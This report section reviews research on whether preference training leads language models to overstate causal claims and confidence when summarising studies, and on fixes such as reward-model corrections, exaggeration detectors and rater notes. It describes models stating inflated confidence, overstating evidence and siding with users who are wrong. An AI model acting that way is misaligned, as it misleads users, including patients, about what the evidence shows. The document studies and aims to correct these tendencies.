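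Peters and Chin-Yee reason that if preference training makes models overgeneralise, a model still in development should do so less than a finished one. ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a preview, produced 41 broad conclusions, compared with 65 for ChatGPT-4o. This seems to support the conjecture, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not a preview, produced 40. A company may also release a preview after most of the preference training is complete.

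Preference training alone can't easily explain why Claude differs from other models, because Anthropic also trains its models on people's preferences. Anthropic's raters may have had different tastes or instructions, but the cause could equally be something else. Commercial models also differ in size, training text and hidden instructions, so comparisons between them are observational and have many possible confounders.

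One of these is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature is separate from preference training, and the researchers could not see its value in the chat versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

Length is another possible confounder. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as broad if it contained even one broad statement, and they did not adjust for length. If each statement had a 10% chance of being broad, a summary with three statements would be counted 27% of the time and one with eight would be counted 57% of the time. Raters often reward longer answers, so preference training could increase the number of broad summaries by making them longer, without making any individual statement broader.

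A study could avoid most of these problems by comparing one model before and after its preference training, with the same temperature and length limit both times. Zamaraeva and colleagues made this kind of before-and-after comparison for the phrase "rather than". Coders would also need to count causal claims separately from broad ones.

The generics study provides some evidence that people don't prefer sweeping statements. When Peters and colleagues asked laypeople how best to report the finding about treatment XYZ, 106 of the 163 who answered chose "This study suggests" and only 12 chose the generic. Many participants disliked "might" because it seemed too vague, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters dislike doubt.

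Raters comparing whole answers may be less careful than people choosing among four short sentences. All four sentences also described XYZ as an effective treatment, so participants could not choose one that reported only an association.

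## Ways to stop preference training from rewarding overstatement

Developers can guard against causal overstatement without first proving that raters reward it. They could correct the reward model, check each answer against its source, or change what raters see and what they are asked. But researchers have mostly tested reward corrections on other faults, such as overconfidence and jargon, and have tested claim checks on press releases and news reports rather than on AI answers.

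### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked language models to follow each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. Preference-trained models mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models gave a wider range of scores.

To see whether reward models encouraged this, the researchers made two copies of each existing answer and added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. The copies were otherwise identical, so the stated confidence must have made the difference.

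Leng and colleagues then tested two corrections. One retrains the reward model on high-confidence and low-confidence copies of both answers in a pair. It learns to prefer high confidence in the answer raters chose and low confidence in the one they rejected. The other correction keeps the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

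Here r is the answer's score without the stated confidence, the average is a running average of recent scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 0. A good answer with r = 1 gets a reward of 1.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.2 if it states 0.1. A poor answer with r = −1 gets −1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.2 at 0.1. Stating higher confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

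The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice common-sense questions. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Calibration error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 20.8 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary preference training | 17.3 | 76.4% |
| With the retrained reward model | 12.1 | 77.1% |
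| With the adjusted reward | 4.6 | 77.0% |

Both corrections reduced the error without lowering accuracy, and they also helped on most of the other five question sets and with a second small model. Ordinary training reduced the error here too, probably because the model answered more questions correctly, although Leng and colleagues say such training generally harms calibration.

On these questions, the adjusted reward did not make the models' stated confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 59% of the time before preference training and 58% with the adjusted reward, counting ties as half. The model stated lower confidence in its answers generally, whether they were right or wrong. A similar correction for causal claims might make a model write "causes"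 less often without making it any better at distinguishing a trial from a survey.

The retraining method also relies on raters' choices to tell good answers from bad ones. That is reasonable for confidence, but it would fail for causal claims if raters choose overstated answers. Developers would need another source of information about what each study can support.

### Training on matched answers

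Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features that reward models might favour too much: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any other changes from rewriting, such as polish, would affect both.

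For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The result for jargon shows why matched pairs are useful. In the reward models' training data, raters chose answers with jargon slightly more often than answers without it. In the matched pairs, people preferred the version with jargon about 21% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. The raters probably chose the answers with jargon for other reasons, although different people judged the matched pairs, and jargon may have been more noticeable in them.

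Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which neither answer originally had the feature. They added the feature to the answer raters had rejected and trained the models to prefer the answer raters had chosen. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

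| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. For vagueness, the researchers themselves served as the human judges because the questions required expert knowledge, so the largest gain partly measures agreement with the people who designed the correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two small increases to overcorrection. The reward models had not favoured lists or agreement more than people did, so training them to dislike these features moved them further from human judgement.

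A developer could use the same method for causal claims by rewriting rejected answers to say "causes". But the causal version would be the rejected answer in every added pair, including pairs about randomised trials, so the reward model would learn to penalise causal words in general.

### Biases that remain in newer reward models

These corrections have not solved the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A good reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last. All five models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy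 at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues corrected this without retraining the reward model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. They averaged these lists separately for hedged and plain answers, and treated the difference between the two averages as the model's internal signal for hedging. They then removed that signal from each new answer's list before the model scored it.

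The corrected models penalised hedges less, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. They still preferred plain answers on questions they could answer correctly, and tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they got wrong. This is encouraging because the models did not simply become indifferent to confidence.

The same method was less reliable when answers stated low, medium or high confidence. In one model, fully removing the signal raised the correlation between the favoured confidence level and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. A weaker correction avoided this drop, so developers would have to tune the method for each model.

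Efforts to correct length bias also went too far. Developers trained several newer models on data selected to avoid a preference for long answers, and these models now sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the models' tendency to side with users who were wrong without also reducing it for users who were right, or causing some other loss. They did not test causal wording, but it may pose a similar problem, since "causes" is correct for some studies and wrong for others. Removing a reward model's signal for causal words could stop it from favouring overstatement, but might also stop it from rewarding a causal claim that a trial supports.

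### Comparing a summary with its source

A developer could also check the claims in an answer directly. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022), Wright argues that ordinary fact-checking, which labels claims true or false, misses the subtle ways reports change scientific findings. He recommends finding the passage that reports the same result and measuring what has changed.

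*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) introduces a program that does this for claim strength. It separately labels the main finding in a paper's abstract and in its press release as 0 (no relation), 1 (correlation), 2 (hedged causal claim) or 3 (direct causal claim). If the press release has the higher label, the program reports an exaggeration. The table applies the same rule to an AI summary of a survey about coffee, assuming that the program labels every sentence correctly.

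| Abstract | AI summary | Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is associated with" | "is linked to" | 1 and 1 | Same strength |
| "is associated with" | "might increase" | 1 and 2 | Exaggerated |
| "is associated with" | "increases" | 1 and 3 | Exaggerated |
| "increases" | "increases" | 3 and 3 | Same strength |

The check would catch the plain overstatement in the third row. It would also flag the second row, although most readers don't see "might increase" as the stronger claim. It would pass the last row, even though a survey cannot support "increases", because it compares the answer with the abstract and ignores the study's design. It would also miss an unsupported explanation elsewhere in the answer, since it compares only the sentences that state the main finding.

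Wright and Augenstein tested their program mostly on press releases from the British studies by Sumner, Bratton and their colleagues. The best version scored 61 out of 100 on macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of a program's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict, giving each equal weight. A program that always answered "same strength" would be right about 61% of the time, because most press releases matched their abstracts, but its macro-F1 would be about 25.

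The program had the most trouble with direct causal claims. It often made mistakes when one text made a direct causal claim and the other a hedged one, or when both made direct ones. It did best when both texts were correlational, or when a press release exaggerated a correlational abstract. It should therefore be better at catching a change from "is associated with" to "increases" than one from "might increase" to "increases". Wright and Augenstein advise caution in using such programs in practice.

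Later results were no better. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* describes programs trained on findings from papers, news articles and tweets in four fields. The best program distinguished causal, correlational and unclear statements with a macro-F1 of 57. Three general-purpose language models given only instructions and examples scored 46 or less. Those models date from around 2023, so current ones may do considerably better.

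Better models would not remove the disagreement about the right labels. The people who labelled the findings had degrees in the relevant field or a related one, yet their agreement about causality was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement this large makes it hard to know how many of a program's apparent errors are real.

Even fairly small error rates matter if the check affects the reward. If 20 of every 100 summaries overstate a cause, a check that catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the others would penalise 14 overstated summaries and 12 accurate ones. Training would also favour any overstatement the check misses. For example, if the check looks only at the main claim, a model could learn to put its causal claims in the next sentence.

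Checking a text's tone would not replace checking its causal claims. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, trained a program to score how assertive a text sounds, using 800 texts that people had rated. Its average squared error was less than half that of earlier methods. But even an accurate measure of tone could miss the difference between "is associated with" and "causes", because the two can sound equally assertive.

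### Changing what raters see and are asked

Raters who compare answers without seeing the study have little basis for penalising an unsupported causal claim. A developer could show them a short note such as "This was a survey. The researchers did not ask about smoking, which could explain the result."

Readers took a study's design into account when Steffens and colleagues explained it to them, and a similar note had a modest effect in the experiment by Isch and colleagues. Neither experiment asked people to choose between AI answers, so using such notes in preference training is a proposal based on how readers behave. A note that names a specific confounder might work better than a general warning, but these experiments didn't test that either.

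Developers could also ask raters to judge claim strength separately. When raters give only one overall verdict, a clear and detailed answer can win despite an overstated claim. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* reports that people in pilot studies agreed very little when they labelled causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism together, so the researchers made each one a separate task. Agreement about causality was still poor after this change, so a separate question would also need clear definitions and examples.

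Asking raters separate questions can also affect their overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that asking about causation first could make raters more alert to overstatement, but it could also make them suspicious of every causal claim, including correct ones. It would be safer to ask what the answer claims and what the study can support, then penalise the answer only if the two don't match.

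Using expert raters may not be enough to solve the problem. In the experiment by Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues, psychologists marked down the word "causes" but were no warier of causal advice when the summary said "predicts". Experts might therefore be more useful if they judged whether a study supports a causal claim, while other raters judged how clear and helpful the answer is.

### Why the reward must depend on the evidence

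The simplest correction would be to subtract a little from the reward whenever an answer uses a causal word. Its main drawback is that it would also penalise correct causal claims. Suppose a model summarises surveys and well-run randomised trials that found clear effects, and uses causal wording in half of its summaries of each. That wording is right only for the trials. The table shows what happens if the correction subtracts 0.2 from the reward, raters are otherwise indifferent to the wording, and β (which controls how closely the trained model stays to its starting version) is 0.1.

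| Correction | Causal wording for surveys | Causal wording for trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty for all causal words | 12% | 12% |
| Penalty for surveys, bonus for trials | 12% | 88% |

If half of the studies are trials, the model still words half of its summaries wrongly under the general penalty, because it overstates surveys less often but understates trials more often by the same amount. If only a fifth are trials, the general penalty reduces the error rate from 50% to 27%, while the correction that depends on the study's design reduces it to 12%.

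Overstating or understating the evidence that a medicine works could harm a patient. If a good trial has shown that a medicine prevents heart attacks, someone who reads only that it "is associated with" fewer of them may decide not to take it.

Leng and colleagues' retraining method could be adapted to reward wording that fits each study's design. Developers could write a causal and an associational summary of a survey finding and train the reward model to score the associational one higher. They could then present the same finding as the result of a randomised trial and train the model to score the causal summary higher. Each wording would be correct equally often, so the reward model could succeed only by using the study design. None of the reward corrections described above used such pairs.

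Study design is a reasonable guide to causal wording in a summary of one paper, but it is not enough for a general question. A user who asks whether smoking causes lung cancer should get a plain "yes", although the evidence in people is mostly observational. A reward that allowed causal words only after randomised trials would push the model towards "smoking is associated with lung cancer", which understates what researchers know. For such questions, the reward would have to reflect the evidence as a whole, which a program cannot assess by comparing an answer with a single source.
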